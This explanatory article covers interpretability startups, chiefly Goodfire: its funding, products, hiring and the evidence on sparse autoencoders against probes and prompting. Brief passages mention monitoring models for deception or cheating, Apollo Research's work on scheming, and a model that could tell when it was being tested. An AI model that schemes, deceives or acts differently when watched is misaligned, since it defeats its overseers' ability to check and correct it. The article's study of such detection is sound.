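# Interpretability startups: their effect on research norms and public understanding

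## What are interpretability startups?

Interpretability is the study of how a trained AI model computes its outputs. An interpretability startup is a young, investor-funded company that hopes to profit mainly from interpretability research or tools. Investors began putting substantial sums into these companies in 2024. The best known is San Francisco-based Goodfire, which raised three funding rounds in about eighteen months and was valued at $1.25 billion in February 2026.

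Before that, most interpretability research came from university groups, nonprofits and the in-house teams of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A startup works under different pressures because it has to find customers. That gives it a reason to make its methods work on real problems, but also to keep some methods private and present results favorably. It is open to dispute whether interpretability startups do more good than harm to research and to what the public believes about AI. Most of the public record concerns Goodfire, so general claims about these startups are often claims about that one company.

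### How researchers look inside a model

Developers train a language model rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They run training data through a neural network, a very large set of simulated neurons, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between them, which are the model's parameters. Anyone who holds the model can read every parameter and watch which neurons respond to a given text, but working out what the numbers mean is hard. Mechanistic interpretability, the branch in which Goodfire works, tries to identify the computation that the model's internal parts carry out. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* expresses the hope that engineers could one day turn down the parts of a model that produce cheating or deception, and monitor a running model for signs of either. It also describes the field as very far from that point.

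In an example based on one in Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, a model has three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 fire together when the text is about a cat, 1 and 3 when it is about a chair, and 2 and 3 when it is about bread. Written as lists, a cat is (1, 1, 0), a chair is (1, 0, 1) and bread is (0, 1, 1). Each list is a feature, meaning a pattern of activity inside the model that corresponds to a concept. No single neuron stands for cats. Neuron 1, for example, also fires for chairs, which makes it polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several apparently unrelated things.

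Four neurons can form six pairs, and a hundred can form 4,950. Superposition is the hypothesis that a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by representing them with overlapping combinations of neurons. This overlap can make the activity ambiguous. With four neurons, if the pairs 1–2 and 3–4 are active together, all four neurons fire, and the pairs 1–3 and 2–4 would produce the same activity. The code is readable only if few concepts are active at once.

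The idea that a single neuron can pack together unrelated concepts is still a hypothesis. A much-cited neuron in an image model fired for both foxes' faces and the fronts of cars, which looked like an arbitrary combination. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, argued that the neuron detects pointed shapes, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

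A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity to detect one property. To build one for cats, a researcher can record the activity on texts about cats and on other texts, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first. In the toy network, the cat average is (1, 1, 0) and the average of chair and bread is (½, ½, 1), so the difference is (½, ½, −1). The probe uses these three numbers as weights. It multiplies each neuron's activity by its weight and adds up the results. A cat scores 1, while a chair and bread each score −½, so a threshold at zero separates them. Real probes have more neurons and noisier data, but the arithmetic is similar. Probes are already in commercial use. Booth reported in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that Anthropic uses them to flag potential trouble before an answer reaches the user.

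A probe can find only what its builder decided to look for. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no such list. It is a small network that takes the model's activity x and rewrites it as a longer list of feature strengths f₁, f₂, … fₘ, none of them negative and most of them zero. From that list it rebuilds an approximation x̂ of the original activity. In a standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₘ)

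The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises switching on many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Trained only on thousands of number triples from the toy network, a successful SAE would recover three features. A person or another AI model would then look at the texts that activate each feature and label the features "cat", "chair" and "bread".

A good deal can go wrong with the labels. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature that researchers took to mean "God" but that, on closer inspection, might respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text, or to text with no logical connection at all.

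Steering changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs. Adding a multiple of (1, 1, 0) to the toy network's activity during a sentence about furniture should make the output drift towards cats. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, described a Goodfire demonstration in which users suppressed features instead. They searched a language model for features related to celebrities and set them to negative values. The altered model could say only that Brad Pitt was "a human who designs and creates things".

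Steering is also one way to check an explanation, because changing a feature can show whether it helps cause a behaviour or merely accompanies it. A related check is to remove a component and see whether the output changes. If it doesn't, the component was probably not involved. Goodfire's SPD method uses this principle, according to SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026).

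### Goodfire's founding and funding

Eric Ho, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath founded Goodfire in June 2024. Ho and Balsam had worked together at RippleMatch, a recruiting company that Ho started. McGrath had founded DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, according to Goodfire's seed round announcement. They deliberately formed a company rather than a charity. According to Contrary Research, Ho argued in December 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum whose members have long been interested in AI risk, that for-profit organisations could grow far more quickly than a nonprofit and would raise money from different sources.

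The amounts and investors below come from Goodfire's seed press release and its announcements *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* and *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI*.

| Round | Date | Amount | Lead investor | Other investors include | Announced valuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | August 2024 | $7 million | Lightspeed Venture Partners | Menlo Ventures, South Park Commons, Work-Bench, Juniper Ventures | None |
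| Series A | April 2025 | $50 million | Menlo Ventures | Lightspeed, Anthropic, B Capital, Work-Bench, Wing | None |
| Series B | February 2026 | $150 million | B Capital | DFJ Growth, Salesforce Ventures, Menlo, Lightspeed, Eric Schmidt | $1.25 billion |

These rounds add up to $207 million. In Bloomberg's *AI interpretability startup Goodfire raised a $150M Series B*, Torrence reported a total of $209 million, $2 million more than the three announcements account for. Anthropic, a frontier developer, has invested in the company. OpenAI, another frontier developer, explored buying it, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*.

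Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. In its seed press release, Goodfire described that purpose as advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems. This legal form lets directors weigh the purpose against shareholders' interests, but it does not require the company to publish its methods or let outside researchers check its results.

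### What such a company sells

On business models the evidence comes almost entirely from Goodfire, whose offer has changed a good deal in a short time.

Goodfire launched its first main product, Ember, in December 2024. Ember was an interface to language models that Goodfire ran on its own computers. Goodfire had recorded the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose parameters Meta had released, and trained SAEs on the recordings. Customers could search the resulting features, see which were active, and turn them up or down. Contrary Research gives early prices of $0.35 per million tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes) for a small model and $1.90 for a large one. Companies usually sell access to language models this way, and Ember added the feature controls.

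The later product, Silico, is closer to a research workbench. Goodfire's *Build AI models the way you write software* describes diagnostics for a customer's own model, tools to trace and correct its failures, and an AI agent that plans and runs experiments. Individual researchers can download a version for macOS, and companies can install one on their own infrastructure, according to Verdantix. The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, in its introduction to an interview with Balsam, reported that Silico costs enterprises $1,000 per user per month and that special pricing and grants for safety researchers would follow.

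That is $12,000 a year for one user. Research projects that Goodfire staffs with its own engineers can cost seven figures. Goodfire's *Silico Terms of Use* includes field engineering support and research collaboration in its services as well as software, so a customer may be paying mainly for the tool or mainly for the specialists' work.

Monitoring is a second line of business. In its simplest form, a monitor triggers a response when a feature's activity passes a threshold. In one example from Goodfire's Ember, the system switched to more detailed coding instructions when a feature that Goodfire had labelled as a user's request for code became active enough. The same mechanism can detect unwanted content or behavior, and Goodfire now offers monitors that run while a customer's model is in use.

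Goodfire also sells help in changing what a model learns, which it calls "intentional design". Ordinary training rewards or penalises a model's outputs. Goodfire adds information from inside the model, so that engineers can try to shape a particular behaviour directly. As its leading example, the company reports halving a language model's hallucinations (confident false statements).

Some of this work happens before training starts. In September 2026 Ai2, an institute that releases its models and training tools openly, described how Goodfire had used those tools to predict changes in a model's behaviour and trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples.

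Interpretability startups also work with scientific partners, who want to find any patterns a model has learned from biological data that biologists have not described. Goodfire worked with the Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, to train SAEs on one layer of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences. Contrary Research reports features that matched known structures, such as the boundaries between coding and non-coding stretches of a gene. Matches with known biology help validate the method.

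Goodfire also worked with Prima Mente, a healthcare startup whose model looks for Alzheimer's disease in fragments of DNA that circulate in the blood. Goodfire found that the model relied mainly on the length of the fragments, a signal that Goodfire says was new to the scientific literature. By its own assessment, this is the first major finding in the natural sciences to come from reverse-engineering such a model.

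Some startups also do work for frontier developers, where access to models matters more than price. Most interpretability methods need a model's parameters or internal activity, and the developers of the most capable commercial models usually keep both private. A startup can study openly released models without permission, but it needs the developer to grant access to private ones.

On 16 November 2026, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI made agreements with Goodfire and three organisations that evaluate AI systems, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce. OpenAI calls the arrangement an embedded assessment, in which outside researchers work inside the developer for an extended period with access to its models and systems. Goodfire's staff will analyse models during training runs, both for debugging and for alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers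 intend. Goodfire's role is between that of an outside evaluator and a contractor. Its "primary audience" is OpenAI's own researchers, but it will also publish its findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

### Other companies in the field

Goodfire's competitors are much smaller. Contrary Research profiled three of them in about August 2025. Tilde, founded in 2024, had raised $8 million, about 4% of what Goodfire has raised. It had released Sieve, a set of tools for applying SAEs, and was moving towards infrastructure that would make interpretability models cheaper to train. Contrary calls Ember the world's first product for mechanistic interpretability research, but dates Sieve one week earlier. Reticular, also founded in 2024, applied SAEs to models that predict protein structure. Wisent, founded in 2025 with £250,000 to £500,000, sold filters that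 customers could tune on a small set of contrasting examples. The filters were fast but gave less detailed explanations. Companies of this size often change direction or close within a year, so these descriptions apply only to the summer of 2025.

Several other companies have built businesses based on interpretability or closely related to it. Guide Labs set out to train models that are readable by design. Leap Laboratories began with tools for finding out what a model has learned. Martian sold a router that sends each query to a suitable model, and presented it as an application of interpretability. Conjecture, a London company, published early work on SAEs and then turned to other projects. None has a public record comparable to Goodfire's. Older explainability vendors such as Fiddler and TruEra sold software that estimates how much each input, such as an applicant's income, contributed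 to a model's decision, without reverse-engineering the model's internal parts.

### Startups, nonprofits, universities and developers' own teams

Interpretability startups use nearly the same methods as other kinds of organisation in the field, and people move between them. Goodfire's staff include founding members of the interpretability efforts at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as professors on leave. An organisation can also have a product without being a startup. Transluce offers Docent, a software tool for analysing the behaviour of AI agents, but it is better described as a research organisation. It publishes a policy on its independence, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* set out what Transluce expected to publish and the conditions its staff would work under.

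Interpretability startups differ from other interpretability groups in who funds them and what the funders expect in return. A startup's investors expect their shares to gain value. A nonprofit has no shareholders and answers to its funders and its charter. University researchers depend on grants and publications, which rewards open work, but few universities can afford the computing power to study the largest models. A frontier developer's own team has the best access to its models, but works for a company with a stake in how those models look.

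Ho's case for a separate company rests partly on access. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview with the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Ho argues that independent research across several laboratories and types of model speeds up progress. An in-house team has little reason to study a competitor's models and seldom has the chance. A startup could study models from many developers, if those developers agree.

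### Research norms and public understanding

Research norms are the practices that keep a field's findings reliable. They matter a great deal in interpretability because a plausible explanation of what a neuron does is easy to produce and hard to refute. Five of these norms are relevant to the startups.

A team has open methods if it publishes enough for outsiders to repeat its work: the full procedure and, where possible, the code, the trained SAE or probe, and the model. Replication means that a different team repeats the work and gets the same result. Replication is a concern with SAEs. Astral Codex Ten reports that different teams mapping the features of the same AI got different results.

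Comparison with baselines means testing a new method against a simpler one that does the same job. If an elaborate analysis of features detects lies 90% of the time but an ordinary probe does equally well, the elaborate analysis has not improved lie detection. Many early attempts to use SAE features for practical work failed this comparison.

Reporting failures means including the features whose labels turned out to be wrong and the interventions that had no effect. Readers who see only the successes cannot tell whether a method works reliably or succeeded only occasionally in many attempts. Startups are under some pressure to leave failures out, since few customers will pay for negative results, although academics who want to publish face similar pressure.

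Disclosure of interests means telling readers who paid for the work, who owns shares in the organisation that did it, and whether the subject of a study is also a customer. Readers can then check the affected findings more closely, though an interest does not make a finding false.

Public understanding is harder to judge, but two tests help. One is whether non-specialists know what the tools can do. Goodfire likened its controls to "brain surgery" on a model in its seed press release, and promised access to a model's "internal thoughts" in its Series A announcement. Readers pass this test if they understand that the tools detect and adjust particular patterns that researchers have identified, in models the researchers have access to, rather than letting engineers read everything a model is about to do.

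The other test is whether non-specialists know how certain the findings are. A result that only its authors have examined, in one small model, deserves less confidence than one that several teams have reproduced on large models. Journalists can explain such limits in a sentence, as Booth did in TIME when he reported that Goodfire had tried a training technique only on models roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

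Without that sort of sentence, even well-informed readers can get the wrong idea. According to an observer quoted by thezvi in *I Can See Everything*, OpenAI staff outside interpretability greeted Cammarata's published argument about neurons with near-religious excitement, while interpretability researchers thought it was fine.

Both tests are about what people believe, so the best evidence would be a survey. Press releases and news articles are weaker evidence because they show what readers were told but not how much of it they absorbed.

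## Do they add people and computing power to the field?

Goodfire has drawn engineers from other industries into interpretability and built a system for studying a model with a trillion parameters. But several of its best-known researchers already worked in the field, so the company has added fewer people to the field than it has hired. There is too little evidence to say whether the same is true of other interpretability startups.

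### The case for private money

Interpretability groups compete with the rest of AI for staff. Frontier developers want engineers who can run a large model across many machines, and can pay them far more than a university or a grant-funded nonprofit can. A startup can come closer to those salaries because its investors expect later sales to cover the cost. Raising money from investors also leaves grants available for other groups.

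Who employs researchers also matters. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry*, which discusses industry's lead over universities, warned that leading models could end up in a few hands, which would reduce competition in research and development. People who know how to study those models would then have few places to work. A startup adds one where interpretability is the main business rather than one department among many.

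Money also buys computing power. To study a model's internal activity, a researcher must load the whole model into the memory of GPUs, the chips that run most AI models. According to *NNsight and NDIF* (2024), a paper on sharing access to large models, running a model with 530 billion parameters takes about one terabyte of GPU memory, more than a single machine then offered. Customers of a commercial model avoid that expense by sharing running copies with thousands of others, but a researcher who needs the internal activity must run an open model or find someone else to run one.

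Whether startups add people and computing power to the field depends on what would have happened without them. If a startup hires only people who would have done interpretability elsewhere, and runs only experiments that others would have run anyway, its money has mostly raised salaries.

### Fellowships, a meeting and lectures

Goodfire announced a fellowship programme on 9 October 2025. Fellows work full time in its San Francisco office for three months, each with a senior researcher, and finish with a paper, a product or infrastructure. Goodfire pays them, covers their computing costs and may offer exceptional fellows a permanent research job. Applicants needed a strong background in machine learning but did not need experience in interpretability. The company especially wanted engineers changing fields, and the skills it listed included signal processing and distributed computing.

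Earlier fellowships were more modest. Goodfire's *Research Fellow, AI Interpretability* describes one that took about 20 hours a week and ended with a blog post. Goodfire's *Research Fellow* (2025) describes a full-time version from May 2025 that required the right to work in the United States and normally offered no visa sponsorship. These conditions ruled out many people abroad who might have entered the field.

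Goodfire's fellowship seeks out newcomers, so it should add people to the field rather than move them around within it. But it is small. Goodfire planned to take "several" fellows, while MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, supported 98 fellows with 57 mentors over ten weeks in the summer of 2025. MATS covers AI safety in general, so only some of the 98 worked on interpretability. Even so, a programme of that size can bring in more newcomers in one summer than a company taking a handful at a time. Goodfire researchers also mentor through MATS, so the two overlap.

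In August 2025, Goodfire and Anthropic organised a meeting of academic and industry researchers called "Interpretability: the next 5 years" and invited participants to write short discussion papers. Potts (2025) published a draft of his, *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, before the meeting. He wanted to recruit more of his colleagues into interpretability, and he thought scepticism about the field was putting them off. To counter this, he proposed deeper theory, richer analysis of phenomena people care about, more cases in which interpretability improves a model, and less dependence on AI safety as the field's purpose.

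If Potts is right, higher salaries will solve only part of the recruitment problem. A company could still help by paying for the work he recommends. His draft records the concerns one participant brought to the meeting, and it can't show whether the meeting changed anyone's research plans.

Goodfire staff also gave three guest lectures in Surya Ganguli's interpretability course at Stanford in autumn 2025, and the company put the recordings online that December. Goodfire's *Stanford Guest Lectures* explains that they were posted because some of the company's research directions had appeared publicly only in the "related work" sections of papers. Students elsewhere can watch the lectures without joining the company, so the recordings are a small but clear addition to the field.

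### Recording a trillion-parameter model

Goodfire's largest public contribution in computing is a system for recording the internal activity of Kimi K2 Thinking, an openly released model with about a trillion parameters. The company described it in February 2026. Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* contrasts this work with *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential 2023 Anthropic study that deliberately used a one-layer model with 512 neurons.

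Training an SAE takes many examples of a model's activity, and larger models need more because they represent more concepts. Goodfire says that tens of millions of tokens can be enough for a small model. For a first look at Kimi K2 Thinking, it recorded one layer's activity on 3 billion tokens, roughly half the length of English Wikipedia. Recording this activity at 100 tokens a second would have taken almost a year. The compressed recordings took up about 33 terabytes.

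The engineers began with SGLang, a free program for running large models quickly. To gain speed, it merges unrelated texts into one batch, cuts long texts into pieces and, for a model this large, splits the calculation across eight GPUs. These methods make the model's activity harder to record, because a careless recording would contain fragments with no indication of which text each came from.

Goodfire's system works in the following way:

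1. The model reads texts prepared in advance and writes nothing. Reading is much faster because the model can process many tokens together, whereas it has to write them one after another.
2. The system takes its recording just after the eight GPUs have combined their results for a layer, so it gets the complete activity and has no fragments to reassemble.
3. It copies the activity into a spare area of GPU memory, and the model carries on without waiting.
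4. A separate process moves the copy to the computer's main memory.
5. Another process sorts the activity back into the original texts, labels each piece with its position, compresses it and writes it to disk.

One machine with eight GPUs processed 14,000 tokens a second. At that rate, 3 billion tokens take about 60 hours, or six hours on ten machines. Goodfire estimates that a simpler approach would have taken closer to a week on the same ten machines.

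The six-hour run used 480 GPU-hours, which would cost $1,920 at an assumed rental price of $4 per GPU-hour. A full week on the same machines would use 13,440 GPU-hours and cost about $54,000. These sums leave out storage, training the SAE and failed attempts, but they suggest that engineering skill was scarcer than computing power. A well-funded university group could rent 80 GPUs for a night, but it would have more trouble hiring people who can rewrite the software that runs on them. A startup's salaries make that hiring easier. Other groups share in the saving only if they can reuse Goodfire's system or rebuild it from the description.

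Goodfire then trained an SAE on the recordings and used its features to steer the model, including while the model was working through a problem. The company measured its system's speed carefully but presented the features and steering mainly through examples. Its figures show that SAE training data can be collected at this scale, but not how accurately the features describe what the model is doing.

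### Where Goodfire's researchers came from

Goodfire is open about having recruited from within the field. When it announced its third funding round, it wrote that its staff had left "startups and nonprofits we founded" and put academic careers on hold. Its company page also mentions engineers from OpenAI, Google and Palantir, a data analysis company.

The table covers eight people whose earlier work is documented. Their histories come from Goodfire's seed announcement, Venture Capital Access Online's *AI Lab Goodfire Raises $150M at $1.25B Valuation* (2026), the MATS mentor pages *Lee Sharkey* and *Lee Sharkey, Lucius Bushnaq*, and an interview on the Latent Space podcast.

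| Person | Before Goodfire | Came from an interpretability group? |
|---|---|---|
| Tom McGrath | Founded DeepMind's interpretability team | Yes |
| Nick Cammarata | OpenAI's interpretability team | Yes |
| Lee Sharkey | Conjecture, then co-founder of Apollo Research | Yes |
| Lucius Bushnaq | Apollo Research | Yes |
| Eric Ho | RippleMatch, a recruiting company | No |
| Dan Balsam | RippleMatch | No |
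| Mark Bissell | Palantir | No |
| Myra Deng | Two Sigma, an investment firm | No |

It is harder to tell whether Leon Bergen, a professor on leave from the University of California, San Diego, is an addition to the field, because how much interpretability research he would have done at the university is unclear from his post there.

The even split in the table is not an estimate for the whole company. The researchers who appear in press releases are famous ones, and they nearly always became famous inside the field, while a software engineer who arrived from a bank may never appear in one. The newcomers have contributed to research as well as to sales and management. Balsam and Deng, for example, are among the five people Goodfire credits with its January 2025 release of SAEs for two Llama models, and Bissell and Balsam co-wrote a guide to using AI agents in interpretability research.

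Total headcount is also a weak measure of what a startup adds to research, because only some of its jobs enlarge the field. A job board put Goodfire at between 51 and 200 employees. Startups Gallery (2026) listed openings for 9 June that included a research scientist, a biology researcher to work with customers and a machine learning engineer, but also a finance manager, a brand lead, a recruiter and someone to generate demand.

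Moving a researcher can still enlarge it indirectly, if the old employer fills the vacancy with a newcomer. Suppose a startup hires *e* people from outside interpretability and *m* from inside it, and newcomers fill a fraction *r* of the vacancies that the second group leaves behind. The field then grows by

e + r × m

With 20 hires of each kind, the gain is 40 people if newcomers fill every vacancy and 20 if they fill none.

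McGrath's old team at Google DeepMind is still at work under Neel Nanda, so his departure did not close it. Apollo Research looks different. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field from January 2025, had six authors from Apollo, including Sharkey and Bushnaq. By May 2026, according to *Apollo Update May 2026* (Apollo Research, 2026), the organisation was focused on scheming (an AI system covertly pursuing its own aims), monitoring coding agents, and governance. Apollo may have dropped reverse-engineering because the team left, or the team may have left because Apollo's priorities were changing.

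Goodfire took over a line of research from Apollo more or less intact. At Apollo, Sharkey's team had begun to develop parameter decomposition, which breaks a model's parameters into simpler components, whereas an SAE breaks up its activity. The team continued the work at Goodfire, which led to the SPD method. The move added no researchers to the field, but it gave the team access to a company's engineers and computers. It may also have kept the team together when its members would otherwise have had to find new funding.

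### Universities and the range of research

Companies were hiring AI researchers away from universities long before interpretability startups existed. Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023 that 21% of new AI PhDs from North American universities went into industry in 2004, and almost 70% did by 2020. MIT IDE's *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a summary from the centre where Ahmed and Thompson worked, adds that industry also increasingly dominates computing power and large datasets.

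A newer study, *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, used OpenAlex, an open database of academic publications, to trace researchers' moves. Young, highly cited scholars from leading institutions were the most likely to leave for industry, and their later research tended to be less novel and have less impact. If the same happened to Goodfire's recruits, the field could lose ideas even as its headcount rose.

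The result may not apply to interpretability startups. Most of the researchers in the study moved to major technology firms, where they may switch to product work, whereas Goodfire's researchers still work on interpretability. A drop after a move also has several possible causes. Companies tend to recruit people at the height of their success, and some of them would have had a quieter few years wherever they worked. Others may do equally good work but publish less of it.

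When a professor leaves for a company, the university loses a supervisor of students as well as a researcher. Goodfire's professors are on leave, so they can return, and a few years at a company might make them better at teaching interpretability. If they stay at Goodfire permanently, some future researchers will have to train elsewhere.

Another worry is that industry narrows what people study. Houssard (2025), in *Towards Industrial Convergence*, reviews earlier work which found that AI research, especially by companies and their academic partners, was concentrating on a limited number of tasks and methods. He then compared university authors, company authors and mixed teams, using about 9,250 papers with published code from four areas of AI. Purely academic papers were still the most common, and they differed clearly from those with industry authors. The mixed teams' questions and methods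 were closer to industry's, and their papers and code were more successful. Companies may pick the strongest academic partners, so their involvement may not explain the success.

Houssard did not examine interpretability separately. In that field, the recent pressure towards narrower goals came from a frontier developer, Google DeepMind. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained why his team there was giving up its ambition to reverse-engineer models completely. It would instead work on problems where it could check a method against today's models and connect the result to a concrete safety goal. One of his examples came from Anthropic, where simple steering had worked better than complex methods on a model that could tell when it was being tested.

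Goodfire kept funding several kinds of reverse-engineering. Its fellows could work on causal analysis, how models memorise text, how a model's internal patterns change, or what biological models have learned. This private money made the field broader than it would have been if every well-funded team had followed DeepMind. Not all of those projects necessarily deserved the money, and Nanda's reasons for changing course apply to some of them. The field's breadth also depends on a single company's plans. If Goodfire had dropped parameter decomposition in 2026, few other employers could have hired the whole team.

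### What the alternatives can offer

Researchers can study large models without joining a startup. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) is an academic project that keeps large open models running on shared computers. Researchers write an experiment with a free tool called NNsight and send it to NDIF, which runs it and returns the internal activity they asked for. If ten groups each need a model for a tenth of the day, they can all share one running copy.

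*NNsight and NDIF* appeared in July 2024, five months before Goodfire launched Ember. Goodfire called Ember the first hosted programming interface for mechanistic interpretability and said it would make large-scale work accessible to the wider community. Unlike NDIF, Ember offered a searchable set of ready-made features. But remote access to the internals of a large open model was coming without venture capital, so Goodfire deserves more credit for the features and convenience than for the access.

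Other noncommercial groups put their resources into different parts of the problem. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, trains models and releases them openly so others can study them. Neuronpedia is a website where anyone can look up SAE features and see which texts activate them, so a student can begin without a GPU. Timaeus, a small nonprofit, studies how a model's internal structure develops during training. People from these groups also help set the field's agenda. Stella Biderman of EleutherAI and Joseph Bloom of Decode Research, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, both co-wrote the survey by Sharkey and colleagues.

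None of these groups can directly replace a company with more than $200 million in investment. A large project needs specialists for months at a time, and a nonprofit on short grants may be unable to promise them a second year. Goodfire can also afford to build a system that takes several attempts. But a public service like NDIF benefits outsiders almost exclusively, while a company has to keep some of what it builds for paying customers. A dollar given to shared infrastructure may therefore help the average university researcher more than a dollar invested in a startup, even if the startup attempts the harder experiment.

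Researchers also need access to private models, which money alone does not secure. The developers' own teams have that access and can use their employers' computers. Goodfire got some access from OpenAI in its embedded assessment, but Transluce, which has no investors to repay, joined the same programme on its own terms.

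## Does having to sell a product improve the methods?

Goodfire built its first product on sparse autoencoders. Within four months of the launch, researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind had each found that simpler methods did similar jobs better. Goodfire has since moved much of its work to other methods, but there is little public evidence that its customers prompted the change. Commercial pressure seems to have improved methods more in monitoring, where customers can count the mistakes.

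### What customers can judge

One argument that selling a product improves the methods is that customers test them in ways that papers don't. A researcher can publish a method that works on a few well-chosen examples, but a customer brings a model and a problem that the researcher did not choose, and will stop paying if the tool doesn't help. Cammarata, who later joined Goodfire, makes a version of this argument in the seed press release, Business Wire's *Goodfire Raises $7M to Break Open the Black Box*. He saw a "critical gap" between research and practical use, and thought that Goodfire was the best team to bridge it. Goodfire's *Our Series B* describes a single platform that the company uses both for its own research and for joint work with customers. The people who build a method can therefore see where it fails on someone else's model.

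Customers may be unable to tell whether a method works. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to write more formally. It strengthens a feature labelled "formal tone", and the answers become more formal. The company is satisfied, though adding a sentence to the prompt might have worked just as well. Finding out would require testing the prompt too, and neither the buyer nor the seller has much reason to do that.

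A customer may also be right to buy something that is merely good enough. A retailer that wants to keep home addresses out of its records needs a filter that catches nearly all of them. It doesn't need to know whether the filter detects the model's concept of an address or some pattern that usually accompanies one, which is the main question for a researcher trying to explain the model.

Whether having to sell a product improves the methods depends largely on what customers can measure without relying on the seller. They can easily count false alarms, but it is much harder for them to tell whether a feature has the right label or whether a cheaper method would have produced the same change.

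### Goodfire's work on Llama 3

In September 2024, three months before it launched Ember, Goodfire released a chat program that let users steer Llama 3 8B, one of Meta's smaller open models. Goodfire's *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* explains how the program worked. The company ran real chatbot conversations through the model, recorded the activity at layer 19 and trained an SAE on the recordings. Claude, Anthropic's language model, labelled the SAE's features. When a user changed a feature, the program altered only the part of the activity that the SAE had captured.

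Goodfire tested both the labels and the SAE. To test a label, it gave a language model the label and four texts, only one of which had activated the feature, and asked it to find that one. The other three came from features with similar labels. Guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. To test the SAE, Goodfire put its reconstruction in place of the real activity and measured the damage to the model's predictions:

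(loss with the SAE − normal loss) / (loss with the activity set to zero − normal loss)

Loss is the model's prediction error. A perfect reconstruction scores 0, and one no better than deleting the activity scores 1. For example, if the loss were normally 2, rose to 2.4 with the SAE and rose to 10 with the activity deleted, the score would be 0.4 / 8, or 0.05.

Goodfire openly reported what went wrong. Some features steered the model reliably, while others that looked very similar had little or no effect. The SAE often contained several features that responded to nearly the same text. Turning up one was usually enough to strengthen a behaviour, but suppressing a behaviour often meant turning down several. The automatic labels, written by Claude, were weakest on many of the most influential features, which tended to fire on punctuation and formatting markers. Claude would describe the punctuation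 and miss the information the feature carried about the surrounding text.

Building a product helped expose these problems, because Goodfire's researchers noticed them while trying out many interventions quickly. They also learned that an SAE trained on conversations gave better controls for a chatbot than one trained on web pages. Goodfire had doubts about the newer SAE designs, but investigating them would have delayed the release, so it kept to an older design.

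None of the published tests compared steering with prompting the model to behave differently, even though the company had promised in its seed press release that interpretability could reduce the need for retraining and "trial-and-error prompt engineering". Anyone choosing between Ember and a better prompt needed that comparison.

### How SAEs compared with a prompt

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) made the comparison in January 2025, a month after Ember's launch. It used two of Google's open Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and sampled 500 concepts for each of two layers in each model. The concepts came from the labels of Gemma Scope, a public set of SAEs that Google had trained on Gemma models, so every concept already had an SAE feature that was supposed to represent it.

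In the steering test, the model answered ordinary instructions while each method tried to work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into the answer. A second language model gave the answer 0, 1 or 2 points for including the concept (*c*), for following the instruction (*i*) and for fluency (*f*). The overall score was the harmonic mean:

3 / (1/c + 1/i + 1/f)

Scores of 2, 2 and 1 give an overall score of 1.5, and a zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero. A model that talks about the bridge in broken English therefore scores zero. The researchers used half the instructions to choose how strongly to steer the model and the other half to score each method.

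Prompting did best, followed by finetuning, which is further training on examples of the wanted behaviour. SAEs did worse than a method that subtracts one average from another, as the cat probe described earlier does.

The second test measured how well each method detected whether a text contained a concept. Some of the texts used the relevant word in a different sense. Subtracting averages was among the best methods, and SAEs were again uncompetitive.

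The simple methods were also cheap. They needed 144 labelled examples for each concept, which cost less than a cent to generate. Potts, who co-wrote *AxBench*, estimates that the computing power to train the whole Gemma Scope collection would cost between $210,000 and $350,000. That collection covers many concepts, so the two costs are not directly comparable. But a customer who wants to detect five kinds of misconduct can pay for only five probes.

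These results don't measure Ember directly. Wu and colleagues tested Google's SAEs on Gemma, while Goodfire had trained its own on Llama models, the largest nearly eight times the size of the larger Gemma. Prompting also has drawbacks, since users can sometimes talk a model out of its instructions and a prompt gives no information about what happens inside the model. But Goodfire had offered feature controls as an alternative to prompting, and according to the best public evidence, prompting worked better.

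### Who persuaded the field

Doubts about SAEs predate Ember. In his notes to a song about the dispute, posted on a Stanford page, Potts recalls that in August 2024 he publicly called the field's rapid convergence on SAEs premature because there was no record of practical successes to justify it. As he remembers it, critical tests carried little weight until influential people who had worked on SAEs began to criticise them. Opinion then changed abruptly, and some people concluded that SAEs were useless when the evidence showed only that they were bad at certain jobs. Potts has worked on rival methods for years, so he isn't a neutral witness, but the dates support his account.

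In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) had done worse than ordinary probes at detecting harmful intent in users' requests. The team decided to put less work into SAEs. It had trained Gemma Scope, a suite of SAEs, so it had a direct interest in the method's success, which made the negative result more convincing.

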